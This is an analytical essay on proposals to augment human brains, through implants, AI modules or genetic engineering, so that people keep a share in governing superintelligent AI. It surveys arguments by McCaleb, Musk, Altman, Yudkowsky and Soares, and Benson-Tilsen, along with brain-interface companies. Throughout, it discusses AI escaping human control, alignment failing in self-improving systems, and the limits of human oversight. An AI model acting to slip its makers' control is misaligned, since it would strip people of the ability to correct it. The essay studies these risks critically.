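# Augmenting human brains with AI modules or biotechnology so that people can keep a share in governing AI

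## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

Human intelligence augmentation means raising a person's cognitive ability with a device or by changing their biology. People have written about machines that amplify intelligence since the 1950s, mostly as a way to solve harder problems. Some researchers and entrepreneurs now propose augmentation as a way for humans to keep a part in AI governance, which means deciding what AI systems people may build and what those systems may do, and checking that these decisions are followed. They worry about superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task.

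The argument is a chain of claims:

1. AI systems will come to exceed human ability.
2. People who cannot follow the reasoning of such systems cannot govern them.
3. Devices or biology can raise human ability.
4. So raising it could keep people in charge.

The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb makes a blunt case for augmentation in *We have to Upgrade* (2023), posted on the web forum LessWrong. He considers AI of general human ability inevitable and thinks that people as they are now will lose control soon after it arrives. He doubts that alignment (making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend) would last in a system that is far smarter than its makers and still changing. Even if alignment worked, he argues, cruel people would use an obedient superintelligence cruelly, and humanity is not wise enough for the technology it already has. He concludes that there is no good outcome for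 humans unless they become superintelligent too.

That is much stronger than the argument above, which only says that augmentation could help. The second claim matters most here, but it is too strong as stated. Ministers can oversee nuclear power without being able to do reactor physics because other people can do it, share the minister's interest in avoiding a meltdown, and will contradict a colleague who gets it wrong. The claim becomes plausible once no human experts are left to give advice and only another AI system could explain an AI system's plan. Augmentation would then be a way to give people that advisory role again. This might take only a few people, and they might not need to match the AI systems' abilities.

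The third claim leaves out how much ability people can gain and how soon, and much of the disagreement depends on these two quantities. The fourth claim follows from the third only if the augmented people also use what they have gained on behalf of everyone else.

### Three meanings of a share in governing AI

"Keeping a share" can mean setting policy, checking what AI systems do, or having a vote and holding office in a society that includes them. These roles require very different abilities.

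The familiar form of AI governance is setting policy, as when a parliament decides whether companies may train systems above a certain size, who pays when a system does damage, and whether an army may let one fire a weapon. Legislators have to understand the options and tell good advice from bad, which people of ordinary ability already do in other technical fields. This would become harder if only AI systems could forecast a policy's effects.

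Checking requires much more ability, though not always as much as the AI system has. Someone who could never find the two large prime factors of a number can easily check them by multiplying, and a finished proof is often easier to verify than to find. A plan for an economy or a design for the next AI system cannot be checked so easily. To judge it, a person must follow the reasoning or wait for the consequences. The ability needed therefore rises with that of the AI system. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav argues that if a device makes human supervisors twice as fast or smart, a doubling of the AI system's ability cancels the gain.

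A voter needs moral status, which is the degree to which others must take a being's interests and rights into account, and institutions that act on the result of the vote. The law requires no particular level of intelligence to vote or hold office, since democracies do not weight ballots by test scores. Ability still matters indirectly, because a far more capable persuader might steer the vote.

People could easily have one kind of share in governing AI without the others. A hundred augmented inspectors might keep AI systems in check while eight billion unaugmented people had no more say than before. A whole population might also keep voting while nobody understood what the machines carrying out its decisions were doing. Anyone who proposes augmentation so that "people" keep a share should therefore explain which people they mean and what kind of share those people would have.

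### Brain-computer interfaces and AI modules

Nerve cells in the brain signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), a philosophical survey of AI and human enhancement, divides BCIs into invasive and non-invasive devices. Invasive BCIs use electrodes that a surgeon has to implant. Non-invasive BCIs work from outside the skull, for instance by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up faint voltages at the scalp. Implanted electrodes give a sharper reading but can cause scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage.

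A computer must first be trained to interpret the raw signal. Typically, the user attempts a series of known actions, such as moving a cursor to the left, while the device records brain activity. A learning algorithm finds which patterns of activity go with which attempted action, and then uses them to turn new activity into commands. Current devices are used mainly in medicine. According to Erler and Müller, people with paralysis have used BCIs to control devices such as tablets, wheelchairs, speech synthesisers and robotic limbs.

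A device writes to the brain by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby nerve cells fire. The person may notice this as a touch or a flash of light, depending on where the electrode sits. Erler and Müller describe BCIs that both record and stimulate as still at the research stage. Augmentation by implant depends heavily on stimulation, because a computer that can only read a brain has to send its answers back through the eyes and ears, as ordinary computers do.

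An AI module is an AI system that takes part in a person's thinking through a brain-computer interface (BCI). With a chatbot, the user puts a question into words, types it, reads the reply and decides what to make of it, and can close the window. A module would pick up the problem from brain activity, perhaps before the person had put it into words, and return its contribution as brain activity. The decoding algorithm in a present-day BCI translates what the user is trying to do but takes no part in deciding it, so it is not a module in this sense. A hybrid is a person together with the module joined to them. Bandwidth, the amount of usable information a channel carries each second, limits how closely the two could work. It is measured in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

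It is unclear what joining would involve beyond this. niplav quotes an account by the writer Tim Urban in which Elon Musk, a founder of the implant company Neuralink, imagines an added layer of the mind that feels like part of the person. When the AI solves a problem, the person thinks "I got it", much as a hungry person does not say that their limbic system is hungry. niplav finds no explanation of how such merging would work and sketches some possibilities: the human could rate outcomes for the AI system, take over a piece of its thinking such as long-term planning, or override its choices. In all of these the human is a component of the AI system, nearly the reverse of Musk's picture. niplav judges that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction.

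Erler and Müller make a related distinction between enhancements and tools. A calculator does the arithmetic for its users, so they get the right answer without getting any better at arithmetic. If an AI module worked the same way, the hybrid of person and module would be more capable, but the person might not be.

### What a standard deviation of intelligence is

Biological proposals usually state their aims in standard deviations (SD), a unit of distance from the average. Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, rarity grows much faster than the score:

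| SD above average | IQ | Roughly one person in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 44 |
| 3 | 145 | 740 |
| 4 | 160 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 3.5 million |
| 6 | 190 | 1 billion |
| 7 | 205 | 1 trillion (more exactly, 780 billion) |

By this calculation, about eight people now alive are 6 SD above the average, and most likely nobody is at 7. Some advocates of augmentation talk about producing people in that range. The bottom rows are extrapolations, because no test maker can calibrate a test on people who are one in a billion. "7 SD" therefore describes how rare such a person would be, and we can only guess what they could do.

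### From the intelligence amplifier to the paths to superintelligence

The early writers had little interest in changing people themselves. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956), a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), asked how people of average ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond the human intellect, especially social and economic ones. He saw little hope in searching for a genius, since tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. He did not look to selective breeding either. He supposed that the Romans must sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but the steam engine was what transformed physical work.

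For Ashby, solving a problem meant selecting the right answer from a set of candidates, and a small selection can lead to a large one. A man who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber among 50,000 numbers in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Similarly, people might specify a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and leave a machine to reject arrangements until it reached a stable one that met these conditions. Whether people who choose the goal but leave the search to a machine are still governing depends on what the goal leaves out, because many societies that nobody would want to live in could meet those three conditions.

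In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the preparatory work. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. He hoped brains and machines would be "coupled together very tightly", by which he meant rapid exchange through shared displays and languages; he did not propose surgery. He expected that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking, and he looked forward to the period before that. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership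 and fifteen to use it, though Licklider allowed that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

The term "augmentation" comes from *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined it as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. He used Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplification" to describe the intelligence of a whole system, made up of a person and the language, artifacts, methods and training they use, and denied that it implied any attempt to raise native intelligence. His example was an architect who designs a building at a large screen while a computer "clerk" draws the views and calculates when sunlight off a window will dazzle drivers. Someone consulting a chatbot today is much more like that architect than like a human-AI hybrid.

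In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the intellect. He thought that building on human minds would probably be easier than starting from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that a direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits a second would be of great use to stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million, but that adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder. He suggested putting the connections in place while an embryo's brain was still forming, starting with animals.

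Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was safer than building pure AI, but he ended up unconvinced. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of deadly competition have shaped human nature, and that a mind designed from scratch might be gentler.

By 2014 the options had settled into the list in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: AI, whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), and better networks and organisations. According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thought genetic methods might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He was doubtful about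 brain implants because they carry serious health risks, the senses already get information into the brain very well, and the brain itself is probably the bottleneck in other respects. One brain also couldn't simply download information from another, because each stores concepts in its own format.

Bostrom still favoured biological enhancement, but for a very different reason from McCaleb's. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he wrote that enhanced people would not keep up with machines and would hasten the day when machines overtook them, because cleverer people do faster computer science. Even so, he thought it better on balance for more competent people to build and oversee the first superintelligent systems. His argument requires people to be enhanced before those systems are built, but not to match them in intelligence.

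### Four views

McCaleb and others who share his conclusion want to augment people before they lose control of AI, so that humans remain in charge of what follows. A second camp would halt AI development and use the time to augment a small group able to make superintelligence safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, had called for human augmentation by the time *What does LessWrong think of human intelligence augmentation* (2023) appeared. A third group expects machines to overtake even augmented people. The researcher Carl Shulman, in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), estimates that this would happen within a few weeks or months of advanced AI's arrival. The remaining view is that people should stay as they are and nobody should build AI beyond what unaugmented people can govern.

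## The case for upgrading people so that they keep a share of control

People who want humans to upgrade tend to be pessimistic about the alternatives. If nobody can stop AI development or keep a superintelligent system obedient, the only remaining option is to change humans. McCaleb's *We have to Upgrade* presents this argument as four premises and a conclusion, though the argument doesn't need all four.

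### Which premises the conclusion needs

McCaleb starts from the premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of general human ability, seems inevitable. He gives no argument for this because he wrote for readers who already agreed. The policy writer Dean Ball gives one in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*. He argues that strict limits on AI would require a government to watch and coerce economic and personal life to an unprecedented degree, and he suspects that society will take the risk of AI instead. He too concludes that people will need to fuse with machines faster to keep their grasp on the world. The case for augmentation could rest on a weaker premise than McCaleb's, since someone who gave AGI an even chance might still want augmentation as insurance.

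The next premise is that unaugmented people will lose control soon after AGI arrives. In support, McCaleb says that those who expect to stay in charge treat AI as another tool, and that he has seen none of them seriously consider what it means for a machine to be intelligent. He may be right about them, but the weakness of their arguments doesn't show that people will lose control. A better argument for the premise is that an AI system's plans are difficult to check, which could leave people in charge only in name even if no machine ever disobeyed.

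McCaleb then claims that alignment will not last in a system so alien and changeable. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* replied that "alignment is not control", and that a system that starts out well disposed towards people would maintain its own alignment because it has a reason to stay that way. This is a good reply if the first such system does start out well disposed, but McCaleb's readers mostly worry that it won't.

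The last premise is that humans lack the wisdom for the technology they have now, let alone for powerful AI. McCaleb says this premise is enough to support his conclusion even if he is wrong about control or about alignment. Suppose AGI has arrived. If humans keep control of it, their lack of wisdom leads to a bad outcome, as he says. If they lose control and the system's aims drift away from theirs, the outcome is also bad. But humans might instead lose control to a system that goes on looking after them. Their lack of wisdom couldn't ruin that outcome, because they would no longer be making the decisions. Only the premise about alignment rules it out. McCaleb's argument therefore needs the premise about alignment and either the one about control or the one about wisdom.

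Someone who cares specifically about keeping a share in governing AI needs only two premises, that AGI is coming and that unaugmented people will lose control of it. People looked after by a benevolent AI still have no share in governing, so the claims about alignment and wisdom are unnecessary. This shorter argument is harder to attack, but it will persuade only people who would object to losing control even if AI looked after them well.

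Neither version shows that upgrading would work. McCaleb roughly estimates that people will be able to upgrade in about 15 years but will lose control in about six, and he presents the post as a call to change both numbers. He also writes that nobody should want super-powerful humans who are no wiser than before. Awful people who would misuse an obedient AI system would presumably misuse an AI module too. He therefore asks for scalable ways to treat trauma and reduce fear alongside the devices, but he doesn't say what these would be. In the comments he conceded that upgrading "might not even be possible in a way that makes it relevant", and defended it as some hope in a bleak landscape. The case is more convincing as a bet on that hope than as a proof from the four premises.

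### Musk, Altman and Kurzweil on merging

Elon Musk explained why he founded Neuralink in interviews for Tim Urban's 2017 Wait But Why article, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Two years earlier, Musk had told Urban that nobody should build superintelligent AI. By 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect and that he would have to help develop it well. He feared both that a small group would monopolise AI and that AI would escape human control altogether.

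He wanted to prevent a monopoly by spreading the power around. If everyone came from the planet Krypton, he said, there would be no problem, but a lone Superman with Hitler's personality would be one. OpenAI, which he had founded with Sam Altman, would make the technology widely available, and brain interfaces would then connect a piece of it to each person who wanted one. He imagined "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes who, collectively, make decisions about the future". Of all the versions of the proposal, this one comes closest to promising everybody a share of control. It relies on people with similar powers keeping one another in check, which works if defending is about as easy as attacking. But if one person with an AI module could start a pandemic, a billion such people would be more dangerous than a few.

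Musk proposed a faster link between brains and computers as a way to prevent runaway AI. People give computers instructions by moving two thumbs on a phone, and he expected that an AI system with such a slow partner would go off by itself. He argued that the more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. A fast enough link would make the AI part of the person, so no separate AI would be left to turn on them.

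Close integration plausibly needs a fast link. It is much less clear that integration would give the AI system the person's aims, and Musk describes no mechanism for this. A fast link would also give an untrustworthy system a fast route into someone's brain, as Shulman objected to McCaleb. When Urban pointed out that machines would still think far faster than brains, Musk answered that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". That claim is much easier to defend than the claim that the AI would be you.

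Altman, who now runs OpenAI, thinks that the process has already started. Altman, in *The Merge*, a 2017 essay on his blog, writes that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. People then improve the AI, which affects them further. He thinks this probably cannot be stopped. A merge might involve electrodes in the brain, or everyone might just become close friends with a chatbot. He calls it "probably our best-case scenario" because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and he would rather have a single team. Otherwise humans may turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one.)

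Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that the merge had not begun and that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people along. Altman's examples also raise a problem for his own hope, because in each of them the machine influences the user. He adds that no single person understands the algorithms any more and that he found them very hard to resist. If this counts as merging, people can merge with machines and still lose control to them. Anyone who wants a merge in order to keep control has to explain whether people or machines would make the decisions.

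Ray Kurzweil, the AI scientist known for his theory of the "singularity", expects technology to free people from the limits of their biological brains soon. At an event in September 2026, he said that the point of being human is to "go to greater frontiers, expand who we are" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). He wants to merge the smartphone with the brain because a separate device slows people's access to AI. This reason does not depend on AI being dangerous.

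That difference in motive affects how much timing matters. Musk and McCaleb see augmentation as a race against AI, and think it will be no use if AI wins. Musk rejected genetic engineering because a child takes twenty years to grow up, and he wanted merged interfaces before superintelligence got too far ahead. In 2017 he thought people without disabilities could be using such a device in eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well it worked for patients. The technologist Ramez Naam told Urban that this might take fifty years. Altman reported that most guesses for the merge fell between 2025 and 2075, and he expected it sooner than most people did. In 2025 he still wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. If the merge is slow and nobody can stop it, people have less to decide than they would in a race, though Altman still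 called for worldwide coordination. Kurzweil could wait, because greater frontiers will still be there later.

### What the companies have shown so far

Musk's company, Neuralink, has the longest record. On 28 January 2024 a surgeon and a robot placed its first implant in Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and can now move a cursor by thinking about it. The implant reads his intended movements from the motor cortex, and any AI he consults still answers him on a screen, so Vance overstates the case in *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE* magazine, when he describes Arbaugh as having AI fused into his brain. In April 2017 Musk aimed to have a product on the market in about four years, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2017). By October 2026 only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted BCI in clinical trials, at least 21 of them from Neuralink,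 as Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports.

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in seed funding in January 2026. OpenAI led the round, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces*. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it contributed, but ChatAI's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman's Brain-Computer Interface Startup Merge Labs* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that it invested the most. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the company invested because brain-computer interfaces would let people express what they want more directly and interact with AI more naturally, but does not give keeping control of AI as a reason. Alex Blania, another co-founder, comes somewhat closer to the argument for upgrading. He told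 Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that a device to help people understand and imagine more is as important as AGI, because it makes AGI meaningful to them.

Merge plans to read the brain with ultrasound, helped by proteins that attach to nerve cells and make their activity easier to detect. The founders have not said how the proteins would get there. Core Memory presumes they would use a gene therapy, but notes that no existing one could spread widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, which would still require opening the skull. Some of the founders previously worked at a non-profit, Forest Neurotech, whose team used ultrasound to detect brain signals linked to hearing in people with brain injuries, according to Infobae.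 Detecting such signals is a long way from Merge's stated mission of bridging biological and artificial intelligence. Merge said in its launch post that it thinks "in decades rather than years", as Observer reported, and McCaleb's race would be over long before then.

Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain activity into text without surgery, owes the most to Musk's argument. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, says the Wait But Why interview inspired one of its co-founders to go into neurotechnology. She expects to wear a headband in 2027 that picks up her vague reactions to a chart and sends instructions to an AI system. By 2030, she expects AI companies to be training their models directly on Conduit's signals and work on writing to the brain to be under way. By 2035, she expects the AI to feel like a sixth sense. She describes this as a future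 where AI empowers humans instead of replacing them.

Conduit records people's brain activity while they write and trains a model to predict text with a similar meaning. The company represents meanings as lists of numbers and measures how closely the predicted list points in the same direction as the correct one (the cosine similarity). She reports that each tenfold increase in the hours of recorded data raises this score by about the same amount. The trend is a good reason to collect more data, but it does not show how often the model gets a thought right, and she had joined the company less than two weeks before reporting it. Her scenes for the 2030s also depend on writing information to the brain, which recordings of people composing text do not test.

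Subsense, which Kurzweil joined in September 2026 as a product and vision advisor, has produced the fewest results so far. The company wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles that travel to the brain, where magnetic coils in a cap would use them to read or stimulate nerve cells. Oreskovic reports that it has raised $27 million, is experimenting on mice, and displayed a cap that did not work. Its chief executive, Tetiana Aleksandrova, said that some of Kurzweil's ideas "still belong to the future", according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

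### Whether patients and consumers would pay for it

If augmentation has to win a race, someone has to pay for the research. One commenter on McCaleb's post thought the market would fund it, since it's easy to see how BCIs can earn profits. Merge's co-founder Sumner Norman made a similar point to Core Memory, saying that restoration and augmentation lie on a continuum and that devices that restore lost functions will eventually create new ones.

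Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, and Synchron, which places its devices in blood vessels, raised $200 million that November, according to Observer. Science Corporation, which is launching a retinal implant in Europe, raised $230 million, according to Neurotech Reports. The three rounds total $1.08 billion, about four times what Merge and Subsense have raised together. The money is meant first to help people who are paralysed or losing their sight.

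Some of this spending will still help augmentation, because any implant needs safe surgery, electrodes that last and software that can interpret the signals. But a prosthesis only has to restore what the patient lost. Someone who can't move needs an implant in the motor cortex, and someone who can't speak needs one in the speech areas, so companies usually build for one region at a time. Neither patient needs a device that takes part in their reasoning. The continuum argument would look stronger for an implant that restored memory or planning after a brain injury, because that implant would have to work on thought itself.

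The two markets also differ in how much risk is acceptable. An operation that lets a paralysed person use a computer again may be worth considerable danger, but a healthy person, who can already use a keyboard, has less to gain. Will Biederman, who designed a chip that Neuralink licensed, told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in their head. *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Biederman's company, Bridge Neurotech, has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound and no surgery. Research funding also favours patients. A commenter on McCaleb's post who had left a neuroscience PhD complained that academia puts obstacles in the way of enhancing people beyond the normal range.

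Healthy people might accept more risk if they had to compete with AI. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. That would create strong demand, but only for a device that made its users more capable, and none of these companies has demonstrated one.

An easier way to tell a computer what to do could reach consumers sooner. In Bashkansky's scene for 2027, the headband detects that its wearer finds a chart confusing, and an AI system relabels it. This would save her time but wouldn't help her find out whether the chart was wrong. For someone overseeing a superintelligent system, the hard part is understanding its output rather than giving it instructions. Musk complained mainly about how slowly people get information out of their heads, so companies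 could sell the device he asked for without making overseers any better at their job.

The commenter who trusted in profits also suggested a publicly funded effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for a product that does not exist yet. A government that wanted augmented overseers could make such a promise, but it would first have to decide what an overseer must be able to understand and how to test whether a device had helped.

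## The case for enhancing a small group while AI development is halted

Some writers propose that governments halt AI development while a limited number of people, made somewhat smarter than anyone alive, work out how to build a safe superintelligence or negotiate an agreement that stops anyone from building one. These people would never compete with a superintelligence, since none would exist until somebody knew how to align it. The proposals from Musk and McCaleb, by contrast, require augmented people to keep pace with machines for as long as the machines keep improving, which these writers think nobody could do.

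The ability they need therefore depends only on how hard the problem is. niplav's point that doubling the AI system's ability cancels a doubling of the supervisor's doesn't apply while AI isn't improving. But the halt has to hold everywhere until people have been augmented and have finished the work.

### Stopping AI first

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explain their position on augmentation in *Why would making humans smarter help*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely feels right. Alchemists had the same trouble with making gold, but chemistry could still develop because people could learn from failed experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first failure with a superintelligence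 to kill everyone, so they want people who can get the answer right mostly by thinking, as Einstein did when he worked out general relativity from very little evidence.

They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations, and would expect an idea to work only when it does. That takes judgement more than speed or memory, and it isn't obvious that raising intelligence would improve judgement. Isaac Newton, who was about as able as anyone on record, spent decades on alchemy.

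Yudkowsky and Soares oppose giving the problem to an AI system. They argue that a system able to solve it would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposal.

Their endorsement is more cautious than it is reputed to be. They call augmentation the most promising of several paths the world should explore after a shutdown, but they are very uncertain that it would work. They also say that people who dislike the idea can join them in shutting down the AI companies and argue about augmentation later. Augmentation is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032", because even a large number of augmented researchers might need years or decades. If McCaleb is right in guessing that an upgrade is 15 years away and losing control is six years away, they would agree that his upgrade would come too late.

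A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that augmented people who failed at alignment might still design better treaties, policies and professional rules. That could help maintain a halt, but unaugmented people would have to start it by themselves, which is the hardest piece of diplomacy.

### Many people at 7 SD

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) proposes creating many people whose intelligence is 7 SD above the average, slightly beyond the range of people alive today. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, reasons that steering the creation of AGI will probably require answers to philosophical problems, and that the people alive now couldn't find those answers in the few decades available.

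His brief reason for stopping at 7 SD is that changing the process that creates humans carries many risks, and people beyond that level would add to those risks without being necessary. This is a reasonable argument for a ceiling, but he gives little support for the particular floor he sets. If nobody alive can solve the problem, the solvers must be smarter than anyone alive, but it doesn't follow that one more SD would be enough.

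Benson-Tilsen expects to enhance people through germline engineering, which means selecting or changing the genome from which a child develops. He dismisses brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce" because programmers don't know what a computer could calculate for a brain that would make it better at philosophy. He accepts that the children would need time to grow up, and remarks that delaying AGI only helps if you have a way out. Supporters of a halt have to take this seriously, because unless people somehow become able to build AI safely, a halt would have to last forever.

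### Ten linked people and a decisive intervention

A 2026 sequence of LessWrong posts, which includes *telepathy is algorithmically easy*, proposes a much higher target, to be reached with BCIs. It calls for minds 3 to 6 SD beyond the most capable people at the kinds of thinking that matter for extinction risk. If those people are themselves about 6 SD above the average, the target is 9 to 12 SD. The normal curve puts one person in about nine quintillion at 9 SD, and nine quintillion is roughly a billion times the number of people alive. Standard deviations no longer describe anything at that level, and Benson-Tilsen would presumably consider most of the extra enhancement an unnecessary risk.

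The strategic argument is that a few people at the very top have a disproportionate effect on research and politics. Someone with slightly superhuman powers of persuasion could probably negotiate a pause in AI development. A philosopher or mathematician of similar ability would have a better chance of writing an algorithm for corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it. Writers on alignment use the term "pivotal act" for an intervention that removes the danger of someone else building a hostile superintelligence. Many have assumed that only an aligned superintelligence could perform one. If augmented people could do it instead, nobody would need to align a superintelligence first.

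In this version, the group can achieve the halt itself. That avoids asking unaugmented diplomats to do the hardest part, but it brings back the race, because the group has to be ready before anyone builds a superintelligence.

*telepathy is algorithmically easy* puts the chance at "around 30%" that ten people with implants that pass thoughts between them would manage a pivotal act, if the hardware problem were solved. This is one person's guess, with no calculation behind it. The hardware would also be hard to build, since the proposed device would have about a million times the resolution of a research implant with 256 electrodes.

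The post sounds more confident than its evidence justifies. A commenter pointed out that the 68 per cent accuracy figure came from a test in which a computer only had to identify which of ten short phrases a participant had been told to say. The author admitted misreading the study and promised to amend the post, but still expected far better electrodes to make up the difference. Even perfect decoding would not show whether ten linked people reason better than ten people in a room.

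The author names psychosis and a disrupted sense of identity as the main risks. They are about 75 per cent confident that their precautions would prevent acute psychotic effects and, if there were none, about 80 per cent confident of avoiding slower ones. Together, these estimates imply about a 40 per cent chance of some kind of psychosis in the people who would decide the future of AI.

Enhancing a small group also creates a political problem, even if the group stays sane. A person persuasive enough to convince every government to pause AI development could also convince them to do other things. Unaugmented people would still be able to vote, but they might lose most of their control over how they vote.

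### Whether augmented people would stay good

All three versions assume that augmented people would be easier to trust than an AI system of the same ability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Someone modestly smarter would keep the same brain architecture and emotions, and other people could probably still understand them. The companion page adds that people have some chance of telling who is really kind and who is somewhat sociopathic.

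The argument relies on an inference that people make every day. If a neighbour looks after a sick friend, we assume that she cares about him, because caring usually produces that behaviour in us and her brain works much like ours. Developers train an AI system to behave in ways that people approve of, and many different inner workings could produce that behaviour, so the system's kind behaviour is weaker evidence of kindness than the neighbour's.

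Critics answer that nobody can inspect a human brain and confirm its motives either, so anyone who fears a superhuman machine for that reason should also fear a superhuman person with an ordinary desire for status. If decent behaviour is enough to trust the person, then years of decent behaviour from AI systems should be some evidence that they can be trusted too. Believing that minds can stay good as they grow smarter also removes one reason to think alignment is hopeless, which weakens the case for a halt.

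The reply is that enhanced people and AI systems differ in their starting motives and in how much their intelligence would have to grow. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them to work in a well-designed institution. These people would only need to become capable enough to solve alignment, whereas an AI system might have to stay sane while growing into something millions of times larger, and might not have had good motives to begin with.

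This answer is fair for small changes but gets weaker as the changes grow. A person at 7 SD whose genome combines variants that ordinary people already carry would still have a recognisably human brain. Ten people thinking through a shared implant, or a person joined to an AI module, would be much stranger. Benson-Tilsen similarly warns that whole brain emulation carries a much higher risk of distorted values than the other methods he discusses, because its builders would have to fill in many details of the mind by trial and error.

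It is hard to choose people for their character before they are born, because they haven't yet done anything to show it. An institute could wait until the augmented children had grown up and hire only the kindest, but the others would have the same abilities and could work wherever they liked. Adults are easier to screen. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for gene editing in adult brains is a gain of 2 or 3 SD, and about 250,000 people alive are already 4 SD or more above the mean. If editing worked as well on them as on anyone else, an institute could choose the most trustworthy and bring them to 6 or 7 SD. But getting the edits into enough brain cells is difficult, and he doesn't propose this as his main route.

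Good character at the start might not be enough either. *Existential risk of misaligned intelligence augmentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an augmented person or group could communicate and act freely in the world. Anyone with the resources to develop the technology would probably already be unusually powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it is reasonable to fear a power grab, but think careful design of the institution makes the problem tractable. They don't describe that institution, and unaugmented overseers might be unable to follow the augmented researchers' work. The overseers would still be better placed than people who depend on a single AI system, if the researchers were willing to contradict one another in public.

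### How augmentation could raise the risk

Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides of whether smarter people would make an AI catastrophe less likely. He made the favourable case under his blogging name, tsvibt, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk.) One of his main arguments uses the reversal test, which checks for bias towards the status quo. He says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one by coincidence, so raising it would probably help.

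He also expects augmentation to weaken the motive for building AGI. People who want AGI to cure cancer would have less reason to risk building it if millions of human geniuses were already working on cures. AI researchers can now tell themselves that their critics don't understand the technology, but that would be harder if nearly everyone who was obviously smarter and better informed than them said to stop.

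In January 2026 he published *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists every plausible reason he could think of for the opposite conclusion. He says he doesn't believe many of them as stated, though some give him real pause.

One argument for halting AI development during augmentation is that enhanced researchers could otherwise speed up work on AGI as well as on alignment. Suppose AGI is 10 years away and a solution to alignment is 30 years away. If augmentation doubles the speed of both kinds of research, AGI arrives in five years and the solution in 15. Unaligned AGI still comes first, and people have less time to prevent it.

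The speed-up might also help AI capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments at once and see what works, while alignment researchers get less useful feedback and have to do more of their work in sequence. Benson-Tilsen therefore suggests that a larger supply of somewhat smart people would help capabilities research, while alignment would gain mostly from extremely smart ones. This is a better argument for a target as high as 7 SD than the one he gave in 2024. It is also an argument against giving the whole population a modest enhancement.

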